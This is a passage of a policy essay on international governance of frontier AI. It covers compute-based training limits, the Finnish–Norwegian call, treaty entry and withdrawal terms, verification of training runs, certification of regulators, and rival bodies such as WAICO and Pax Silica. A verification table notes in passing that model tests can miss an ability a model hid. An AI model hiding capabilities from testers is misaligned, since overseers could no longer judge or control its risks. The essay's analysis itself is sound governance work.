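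A state that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other relevant assets, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and does not require a departing state to dismantle anything first.

The plan depends heavily on both powers joining at the start, because a coalition with only one would leave the other free to train models and supply chips to outsiders. A halt also gets harder to enforce as algorithms and hardware improve, so expanding membership over decades, as trade and nuclear agreements did, could take too long.

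### What other states could object to

India could complain that the halt would preserve the leaders' advantage. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but leave current, safe applications available. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Chinese and American companies could therefore keep using models that an Indian company could no longer match by training its own.

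Supporters can answer that the two leaders would give up the most, since their companies were about to build the next models, and that anyone can download DeepSeek-R1. This answer is somewhat persuasive for open-weight models but much less so for closed ones, which their owners would still control throughout the halt.

Smaller states could object to having rules changed without their consent. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Suppose a university in Jakarta owns 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most it could keep outside a monitored facility. If each chip works at half of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the university reaches the lower limit after:

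10²² ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

Indonesia's researchers would have to ask permission for anything longer. In an emergency, the coalition's technical body could also change the limits immediately. The change would last 30 days unless the executive council, on which Indonesia might have no seat, objected. The need to respond quickly is a good reason to allow fast temporary decisions, but a weaker reason to give two states permanent control.

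Governments outside the agreement could object that they never consented to it. MIRI argues for acting against outsiders anyway because one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. A government might accept that danger and still ask who would judge the evidence, since the United States and China could accuse a competitor for other reasons. It could ask for independent experts to examine the evidence and for a wider group of states to approve any action beyond sanctions.

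Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A text written by two powers would be hard to reconcile with that demand unless other countries could change it before it became final, as they did in Geneva in 1967–68.

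### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland and Norway have tried the opposite order, gathering willing states first and the two leading powers later. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. The appeal, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three requests.

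| Addressed to | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation | Who would make the tests mandatory |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and access to expertise in all regions | Who would pay |
| UN members | Explore an international institution for frontier AI | Its members, powers and budget |

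The proposed institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A threshold might be a model's ability to do AI research without human help. The leaders don't define any thresholds or say what states should do after they convene. They ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms, which could reassure governments tired of new organisations.

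Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Other leaders can still sign the text.

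This group is more varied than the G7. It includes Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which has also signed WAICO's agreement. But 12 of the 20 countries belong to the Council of Europe. No country from Latin America (including Brazil), the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch, and neither did France, Britain, Japan or Indonesia.

The United States and China did not sign. Even if the 20 governments imposed strict rules on every data centre in their territory, the rules would cover at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, according to the UN scientific panel's estimate. The governments could have more influence by barring companies from selling untested models in their markets, or through the Netherlands, which hosts a vital supplier of chipmaking machines, but the call doesn't commit them to either.

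Norwegian critics raised this weakness at once. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, Eriksen (2026) quotes AI professor Morten Goodwin as saying that the appeal has no real power and that Støre's signature doesn't control what an American company develops. Law professor Malcolm Langford called the appeal a promise to want rules, without a treaty, obligations or sanctions. Støre accepts that international control can succeed only if the United States and China take part.

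The critics are right about the appeal's present force, but Goodwin himself doesn't rule out some long-term value, and it may help in two ways. It puts Kenya and South Africa among the first supporters of a proposed institution, before anyone has written its charter. It also gives negotiators three functions to discuss, including a trigger for an emergency meeting, which most earlier declarations lacked.

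Meanwhile, AI had become a common subject in diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements at the UN's high-level debate that September mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

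Two further initiatives followed in November. France issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. In it, Finland and other governments joined AI companies in promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth. But American developers signed it, even though their government had stayed out of the Finnish–Norwegian call.

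On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reports that participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of computing chips. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call by Stubb and Støre. The chip pools may matter more for recruitment than the initiative, because they would give states in the Caribbean and Africa a practical reason to take part.

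In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue it. Governments also disagree about the venue. Von der Leyen had signed an appeal for UN members to explore an institution, but two months later the EU objected to a UN draft on AI governance. The EU may have disliked the draft's wording without opposing every UN role, and it will have to explain the difference to the states it wants to recruit.

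### Terms that leave room to grow

Founders need to decide how many members, and which ones, must ratify an agreement before it takes effect. They can't simply apply the Montreal Protocol's rule for chemicals to computing power, because countries' shares of computing power are so unequal. The UN panel's figures are 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else.

| Share of computing power that members must hold | Who could start the agreement | Who could block it alone |
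|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | The United States by itself | The United States |
| 80% | The United States with China, or with half of the others' share | The United States |
| 88% | The United States and China together | Either of them |

A second condition, such as 30 ratifications spread across all regions, would stop one or two powers from bringing the agreement into force alone, but it wouldn't remove their vetoes. Founders can limit the damage from a veto by letting willing states apply some parts provisionally, such as common testing methods. Provisional application can last a long time, since governments applied GATT only provisionally for all of its 47 years.

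The agreement must also set a date for measuring the shares. The ozone negotiators used figures for 1986, so everyone knew which states counted. Figures for AI will go out of date much faster, but if the figures used change every month, a government can't know whether its ratification will bring the agreement into effect.

Transition periods should depend on a state's capabilities as well as its income. Peru, for example, might have three years to create a testing body but have to ban dangerous releases from the first day. If a frontier developer moved there, Peru should lose the extra time. Deadlines tend to slip when poor states get no help to meet them. The WTO's least-developed members originally had until 2006 to apply most of its patent rules, and after several extensions they now have until 2034.

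Privileges for founders may be needed to get a powerful state to join, but they are hard to remove later. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so each can protect its own position. An AI agreement that began with a two-member council could have the council expire after five years unless two-thirds of all members vote to keep it. China and the United States might refuse such a clause. They could instead keep a veto over limits on frontier training and give up control of budgets, admissions and access to computing.

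Later members also need predictable entry terms. Founders could publish one set of conditions and a deadline, perhaps 12 months, for deciding on each application. Applicants would then avoid open-ended bargaining like the WTO's, in which each existing member can ask for extra concessions.

**Reviews** must be frequent enough to keep pace with the technology. Scientific panels assess the ozone rules at least every four years. If developers only doubled the efficiency of AI training each year, a fixed computing limit would, after four years, allow models equivalent to 16 times the original scale. A yearly technical review would be safer, with an extra meeting whenever a model crossed an agreed capability threshold.

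The agreement should specify what happens if a review fails. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty continued. An AI training limit left unchanged would become weaker each year. Members could agree that the technical body's proposed limit applies for six months after a failed review, which would give them a reason to return to the talks.

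A rising number of members can conceal the fact that an agreement has stopped growing in any useful sense. Founders could watch for these signs and agree on a response beforehand:

| Sign of a stall | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Twenty states join, but members' share of frontier computing doesn't change | Negotiate directly with the missing developers' governments |
| Most signatories haven't ratified after two years | Ask which clause or missing staff is holding them back |
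| Applications take longer every year | Let a majority admit states that meet the published conditions |
| Members keep extending the same transition period | Pay for the work or reduce the duty |
| Successive meetings agree only to "explore" a proposal | Let willing members write a protocol that others can join |

Ten more signatures from small states would broaden support for the Finnish–Norwegian call but would not fill its largest gap. Guterres gave governments a year, ending in November 2027. A better sign of growth by then would be talks on an actual text that include the United States or China.

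## Checking that members keep their commitments

Few governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, and even fewer see one before its release. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that received Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If an agreement required such tests, a member such as Ghana would have to trust the results reported by the company or by the US or British government. Members can reduce this dependence by funding a shared body to do the checking and by preferring commitments that most of them can check themselves.

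### What each kind of check can show

| What checkers examine | What they can show | What they can miss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and agencies | Whether a regulator has legal powers, staff and money | Whether it uses them | Almost any state |
| Company reports | Whether a company followed its own safety procedure | Bad results that the company left out | Trained auditors |
| Model tests | A dangerous ability that the model displayed | An ability that it hid or that the testers didn't look for | Many states for open-weight models, very few for closed ones |
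| Large computing sites | The site's size and, with access, how its owner uses it | Other sites that nobody declared | A few states from a distance; inspectors if the host agrees |

Laws are the easiest commitments to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules in four areas and finds that only the EU has binding general AI law in all four. Japan and Kenya cover all four without any binding law. A lawyer in another country, such as Ghana, could repeat that comparison, but it wouldn't show whether companies follow Kenya's guidance.

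Auditors of company reports can already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks and respond to problems. CEPA, an American think tank, says private firms carry out the audits and a 2025 standard sets requirements for those firms. Passing shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model.

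*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits the job of checking computing sites into accounting for the work done in known data centres and making sure nobody has hidden others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a shared facility that all sides have inspected, to analyse sensitive records without revealing them. They consider detailed rules on AI weapons much harder to verify, because armies won't let rivals examine the devices.

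Until that equipment exists, inspectors will have to rely heavily on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. The common body should receive whistleblowers' reports itself, because a scheme run by one member can look like spying to another. In November 2026, for example, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

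### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. It would check whether each state had adopted the common rules and could enforce them, while national regulators would supervise the companies on their own territory. Foreign officials would therefore see few of a developer's secrets.

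As one possible set of rules, they suggest that states license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, companies that use a lot of computing for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Governments often leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, but a member that did so under this version would risk losing its own certificate.

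For Ghana, which hosts no frontier developer, the process might go like this:

1. Parliament passes the licensing law. If no Ghanaian company trains such large models, the law costs local business almost nothing.
2. Ghana asks the organisation to monitor its companies and data centres, so it doesn't have to hire its own specialists. Ghana's authorities still impose any penalties.
3. Auditors examine the law and check that the authorities will act on the monitors' findings. Ghana receives its certificate.
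4. Ghanaian companies can sell AI products to other members. They also become eligible to buy advanced chips, although an exporting country can still refuse for other reasons.
5. Under the stricter version, Ghana bans AI products from uncertified states.

The monitoring service is the part of this proposal most useful to a small state such as Ghana. It would cost less than a national testing agency and give foreign buyers independent evidence that Ghana supervises its companies.

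The trade rule is riskier. Suppose a company in Accra sells European farmers an app that identifies crop diseases, and the app uses a Chinese open-weight model. If China were uncertified, EU members would have to refuse the app even though Ghana had passed every audit. But the company could conceal the model's origin, since customs officers can't recognise it as they might a foreign engine. Trager and colleagues accept that states would need better ways to control trade in software.

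The threat of exclusion would also be weakest against the states whose AI poses the greatest risk. Other countries could easily stop buying AI products from Ghana, but few could give up American models and cloud services if the United States refused certification. Like other membership benefits, the trade rule is therefore more useful for keeping smaller states as members than for recruiting the United States or China.

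### What has happened to the idea since 2023

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start the process at a global summit and to settle the organisation's structure within six months. Governments met at Bletchley Park soon afterwards but didn't agree on such a plan, and they still haven't created a body that certifies AI regulators.

Harack (2024) restated the idea in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, then worked with Trager and others on the technical study of verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would help align national rules, conduct inspections and share benefits. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, would give WAICO the power to monitor compliance. WAICO's founders have not included monitoring among the functions they have announced so far.

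### How poorer states fared under three audit systems

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. In the early 2020s, states met a little under 70% of its requirements on average, and African states met about 60%. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but national regulators can restrict airlines from a state whose supervision they consider inadequate.

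These restrictions can affect large countries. The United States downgraded India from January 2014 to April 2015 and Mexico from 2021 to 2023, which stopped their airlines from adding American routes. But poorer states have faced the broadest bans. In June 2025 the EU barred all or most of the airlines based in 17 states, 12 of them in Africa.

Outside help can improve a state's safety standards without restoring its access to foreign markets. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. But the EU, which had barred Kyrgyz airlines since 2006, still barred them in 2025. Kenya, by contrast, earned the top American safety rating in 2017, and its national airline began flying to New York the next year. An AI agreement should specify in advance which markets a certificate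 will give access to, so that a poor state knows what it will gain by meeting the standard.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has 40 members, and South Africa is the only African one. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they make reforms, and the worst cases on a "black list". Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

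Critics say the lists fall hardest on poor states. In October 2024, 14 of the 24 grey-listed countries were African, although Africa has little more than a quarter of the world's states. A 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, but it was not listed because it had too few other failings to meet the criteria. Supporters can reply that the lists lead to reform. South Africa and Nigeria tightened their controls and left the grey list in October 2025. Trager and colleagues cite a rise in compliance with FATF's recommendations from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

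The critics are right about the burden, even if many listed countries did have weak controls. FATF partly accepted the point in October 2024, when it decided to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. It expected the change to roughly halve the number of poorer countries under review. An AI body should have that rule from the start and first examine the countries that host frontier developers.

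Nuclear safeguards have been less demanding for poor states. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has excused states with very little nuclear material from most reports and routine inspections, and about 100 states have used this exemption. But the original version gave inspectors almost no way to check that a state still qualified. In 2005 the agency began asking these states to declare their material, report any decision to build a nuclear facility and accept inspections when asked. About four-fifths had agreed to the new terms by 2024.

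Saudi Arabia kept the original terms until the end of 2024 while it built its first research reactor. Its proposed nuclear deal with the United States has revived the question of how much access inspectors need. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that the IAEA's director called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory", although they leave out the agency's strongest inspection agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

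An AI agreement could similarly ask Ghana for a one-page declaration each year that it has no large data centre or frontier developer. The lighter duties should end when somebody applies to build such a data centre, rather than when it opens, so that Ghana and the common body have time to prepare.

### Rating states and relying on their reputation

The World Internet Conference report, first dated 2025 and reissued in November 2026, suggests that an international body continuously assess how far each country takes part in AI governance and keeps its commitments. The body would link the results to each country's international reputation, to give states, including large ones, more to lose from violations and to discourage them from withdrawing at will. The report cites the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of members' trade policies as a precedent.

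The schedule of those reviews is worth copying. The four largest traders face one every three years and most small traders every seven, so the heaviest scrutiny falls on the states that matter most. But the reviews carry no penalties, and they didn't stop the United States from blocking the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

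Other evidence also suggests that concern for its reputation alone won't make a great power keep its commitments. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice despite wide criticism, and China rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. FATF's grey list works on smaller countries largely because banks and investors react to it. A poor rating is much less likely to make them avoid the American or Chinese economy.

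A great power's companies may be easier to influence than its government. If hospitals in Brazil and Indonesia bought only models from countries with well-rated regulators, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to ask their governments for better supervision. The two countries compete for those customers, so each would also have an interest in publicizing the other's bad rating. This pressure could help improve testing, but it probably wouldn't stop a government from training a model it considered vital to its security.

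A score based on participation would share the weaknesses of counting signatures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a more demanding scale for rules on AI agents. A country needs only a policy to reach the third-highest tier, but the top tier also requires oversight, traceability and action by regulators. Some of the paper's other criteria, such as whether a country has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024, would favour governments with more staff. Washington and Beijing would also be unlikely to trust each other's ratings. Joint teams of assessors chosen by several regions could do the rating, with a published reply from each rated government.

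### From a question to a suspension

A response to a suspected breach should begin by checking whether there has been a mistake. The deadlines below are suggestions for an agreement that licenses large training runs.

| Step | What happens | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A member asks for an explanation | 10 days to answer | Any member |
| Technical meeting | Experts from both sides compare evidence | 20 days | Either side |
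| Visit | Inspectors from uninvolved states examine the site | 30 days | The common body, unless two-thirds of members object |
| Repair | The state corrects the fault, with money and staff if it lacks them | Up to six months; immediately if the activity is dangerous | The common body |
| Partial suspension | The state loses its vote, shared computing or access to confidential results | Until it complies | Two-thirds of members |
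| Full suspension | The state loses all benefits except the incident channel | Reviewed every six months | Three-quarters of members |

The repair step matters because a state may be unable to comply. In 1995 Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it couldn't stop making ozone-damaging chemicals on time. They offered Russia financial help but restricted its exports of the chemicals, and Russia closed the factories that made them in 2000.

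Suspension can take years. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, four years after the attacks that prompted the vote. Syria remained bound by the treaty. An AI agreement should work the same way, with a suspended state losing benefits but keeping its duties.

#### A disputed training run

Suppose Malaysia belongs to an agreement that requires a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Malaysia has declared a data centre that has 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips and only runs finished models for customers. The United States alleges that a Chinese tenant is training a model there without a licence. It bases this on the site's electricity use, which is 9 megawatts. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, 4,000 chips should need only 6 megawatts.

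The extra 3 megawatts could power 2,000 hidden chips. Malaysia replies within ten days that its cooling system is inefficient. The technical meeting doesn't settle the matter, so inspectors from Brazil, Japan and South Africa visit. They count 4,000 chips and confirm that the cooling system is inefficient.

The visit disproves the claim about hidden chips but not the claim about training. If each declared chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site could reach the limit in less than six days:

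10²⁴ ÷ (4,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 500,000 seconds

The tenant refuses to show its code, so the inspectors ask for records of traffic between the chips, because training uses thousands of chips together for days, while serving customers normally uses smaller groups. The records show that 3,000 chips worked together for nine days. They performed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations if they ran at the assumed speed, which is over the limit, but only about 0.9 × 10²⁴ if they ran at four-fifths of that speed, which is under it.

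The inspectors therefore can't prove a breach, but they have found a weakness in Malaysia's supervision, because its regulator didn't know about a run this large. The common body should require the data centre to record total operations and report any run that reaches half the limit. Suspending Malaysia would be unjustified unless it refused this requirement or the tenant had destroyed records.

Malaysia might also have refused the visit. Iran hasn't let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on resuming inspections couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, Liechtenstein reports. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that the agency called the lack of information a proliferation concern, while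 Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Both concerns can be genuine. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to attack any site that is open to inspection, which would give governments less reason, or less excuse, to keep inspectors out.

The need to protect an accuser's secrets can be another obstacle. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA accepts intelligence from governments but lets only a few staff see it and assesses its accuracy independently. An AI body could do the same, provided that an accused member such as Malaysia receives enough of the evidence to answer it.

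### When a member leaves

Most treaties let states withdraw, partly because governments might otherwise refuse to join. The required notice should be long enough for the remaining members to respond. A developer can train a very large model in about three months, so the three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be too short for an agreement on training limits.

North Korea showed how a state can exploit such a clause. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI agreement should state that if a member cancels its notice and later decides to leave, the full notice period starts again. It should also require a departing member to answer any open questions about its conduct, protect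 the secrets it has learned and continue to allow inspection of any chips it received through the agreement.

The damage from a leading state's departure would depend on the agreement. After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, no other member followed. Under the agreement, each country sets its own climate target, and none has to restrict trade with outsiders. An exchange of AI incident reports could probably survive a similar departure, although it would lose valuable information.

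Neither the United States nor China is likely to keep a limit on frontier training while the other's companies train larger models.

If certification were backed by trade restrictions, members would also have to ban the departing state's AI products. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens their stricter version or ends the agreement. Ghana and Malaysia would have to give up either their certificates or the American models their hospitals and companies relied on.

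The naval treaties between the world wars show two ways to handle a member's departure. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, any of the five members could end the limits for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty that let members exceed its limits if an outsider did, and in 1938 they used that clause to allow larger battleships. An AI agreement could also let members raise a training limit by a fixed amount after a major departure, while keeping tests and incident reports in force. This would be less safe than keeping the original limit, but the remaining members would have a reason to stay, and the agreement would still exist if the departing state wanted to rejoin.

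## Linking rival AI institutions

A government that wants to join an AI body in late 2026 can choose among several, some backed by rival powers. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them a regime complex. Anyone designing AI governance has to start from the existing complex, because neither the United States nor China is about to dissolve the groups it leads. The bodies can still exchange information and use one another's work without merging.

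### Which states belong to rival groups

Every state in the table below belongs to the UN, so all can attend its Global Dialogue and use its scientific panel's reports. Their membership in WAICO and three other groups varies.

BRICS has so far worked on AI mainly through statements. In the one they adopted at Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressed each country's right to develop and regulate the technology, but they didn't create an organisation to carry it out. By then Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined the five earlier members.

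The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does technical work and can't order a company to change a model. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded it in November 2024. In one exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Mandarin.

Pax Silica, an American-led group, deals with the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries supporting a separate statement on AI opportunity.

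| State | WAICO | BRICS | Founded the institutes' network | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Invited | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | No |
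| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The WAICO column is based on the list of 37 signatories in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A 38th state, possibly Singapore, had signed by November.

Kazakhstan is the only state on that list that has also signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Kenya is the only one that helped found the institutes' network. India and the United Arab Emirates are in both BRICS and Pax Silica. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan all signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, although South Africa looks firmly attached to one side in the table.

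Southeast Asia is divided too. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed WAICO's agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. ASEAN has no common position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Teo, Singapore's digital minister, has stressed that incompatible AI standards would make business harder for the country's companies.

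A state can belong to two groups without contradiction. Kazakhstan can reasonably want Chinese training and a place in American supply chains, just as Kenya can want both WAICO's help and the network's testing methods. Problems start when a patron makes membership of one group a reason to refuse membership of another.

### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He argued that nations should rely on their independence and on cooperation between governments instead of bureaucratic management. Consistent with this position, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and its resolution on military AI.

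The administration's second reason concerns supply. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, told Congress that what matters is who will control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do" (New India Abroad, *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*). On this view, chips and minerals give the United States and its partners more security than a treaty would.

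Trade has become the main instrument of American AI diplomacy. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 35 countries say they will support "pro-innovation regulation" and explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack". A government that joins might therefore sell parts of an American package as well as buy one. The statement contains no promise to test models or report accidents.

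In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Helberg calls Pax Silica flexible and a "two-way street", and mentions $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama. The EU, which has the strictest AI law of any large economy, signed the declaration in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure supply chains and new business as the reasons for signing. Evidently, governments that disagree with Washington about regulation may still want American chips.

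Critics object most to the pressure on countries to choose between rival institutions. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell more than a dozen countries that joining China's framework would shut them out of Pax Silica. The article also cites Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, as saying that WAICO could give Singapore technology it can't develop alone and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners. An American ultimatum would force countries to give up Pax Silica to get such benefits from WAICO.

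The United States can reasonably withhold some information, such as a chip factory's security plans, from states that work closely with China. But a training course in Shanghai or a shared form for reporting accidents doesn't reveal such information, so a ban on all membership of WAICO would be much broader than the risk justifies.

Partners may also doubt that American terms will last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited most countries' access to advanced chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it four months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation, describes Pax Silica's promise of access to the full range of AI technology as a complete reversal. It adds that American products will have to compete with local ones in countries such as India.

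The September 2026 agreement with China shows that the United States will exchange safety information with its main rival, which weakens any argument that other states mustn't do so. But the agreement created only a channel and a dialogue, with no organisation above the two governments, and Kratsios insisted that dialogue must not lead to global governance. Two months later the United States was still opposing a larger UN role in civilian AI. American officials are therefore more likely to accept a shared technical procedure than an international authority.

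### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the signing. SESEC lists support for the UN, including work on the Global Digital Compact, among WAICO's three priorities. China's official reason for a separate body is that developing countries need practical help as well as a place to talk. President Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years.

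China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, instead describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an organisation separate from the UN can still carry out UN goals. WAICO has its own council and secretariat and answers to its members, so the General Assembly can't direct it. The Secretary-General's presence at the ceremony doesn't show that the UN controls it. SESEC also leaves open whether members will simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

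WAICO's conduct will show better than its founding text whether it supports the UN or competes with it. It would be supporting the UN if it sent its work to the Global Dialogue and relied on the UN panel's findings. Its council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so it could invite the UN and the institutes' network. If WAICO set up a rival scientific panel, or China asked members to vote together at the UN in return for training, critics who see WAICO as a competitor to the UN would have the better case.

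### The argument over a regime complex

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* for strengthening existing bodies instead of building a central one. They start from two obstacles: states treat AI as a source of advantage over one another, and international institutions were struggling with more members and harder problems before AI arrived.

They then compare the two designs by asking whether each would help states coordinate and whether its decisions would be democratic. A central UN body would have a broad mandate from governments, but it would need unprecedented powers over private companies, and its rules could quickly become outdated. With a set of smaller bodies, progress can continue in one while rivals block another. Climate policy moved in this direction after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when cities and companies began to act alongside governments.

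Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three further reasons. Governing AI requires work on several subjects at once, those subjects require different participants, and governments can start without waiting for a treaty. Kerry and colleagues compare the arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails. They also see duplication as a set of natural experiments, some of which will succeed.

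The internet comparison supports linking the bodies more than leaving them alone. Separate computer networks can exchange data because they all use the same protocols, and AI institutions have nothing similar yet. Roberts and colleagues' claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology has also weakened since 2024, because a few suppliers control advanced chips, and Pax Silica exists largely for that reason. A central body still looks out of reach because Washington would reject it.

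The main argument against a regime complex is that states and companies can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, a practice called forum shopping. If one body requires independent tests of powerful models and another requires only a yearly statement of principles, a government can join the second and tell its public that it takes part in international AI governance. Roberts and colleagues point out that companies can already choose among four standards organisations with overlapping work on AI.

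States can also treat joining an institution as a substitute for acting. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter of UNESCO's members had worked with the agency on implementing its 2021 AI recommendation. Carnegie's paper warns that dissatisfied states may create new bodies that undermine the old ones, and cites cyberspace as an example of how far rivalry between major powers can fragment a field.

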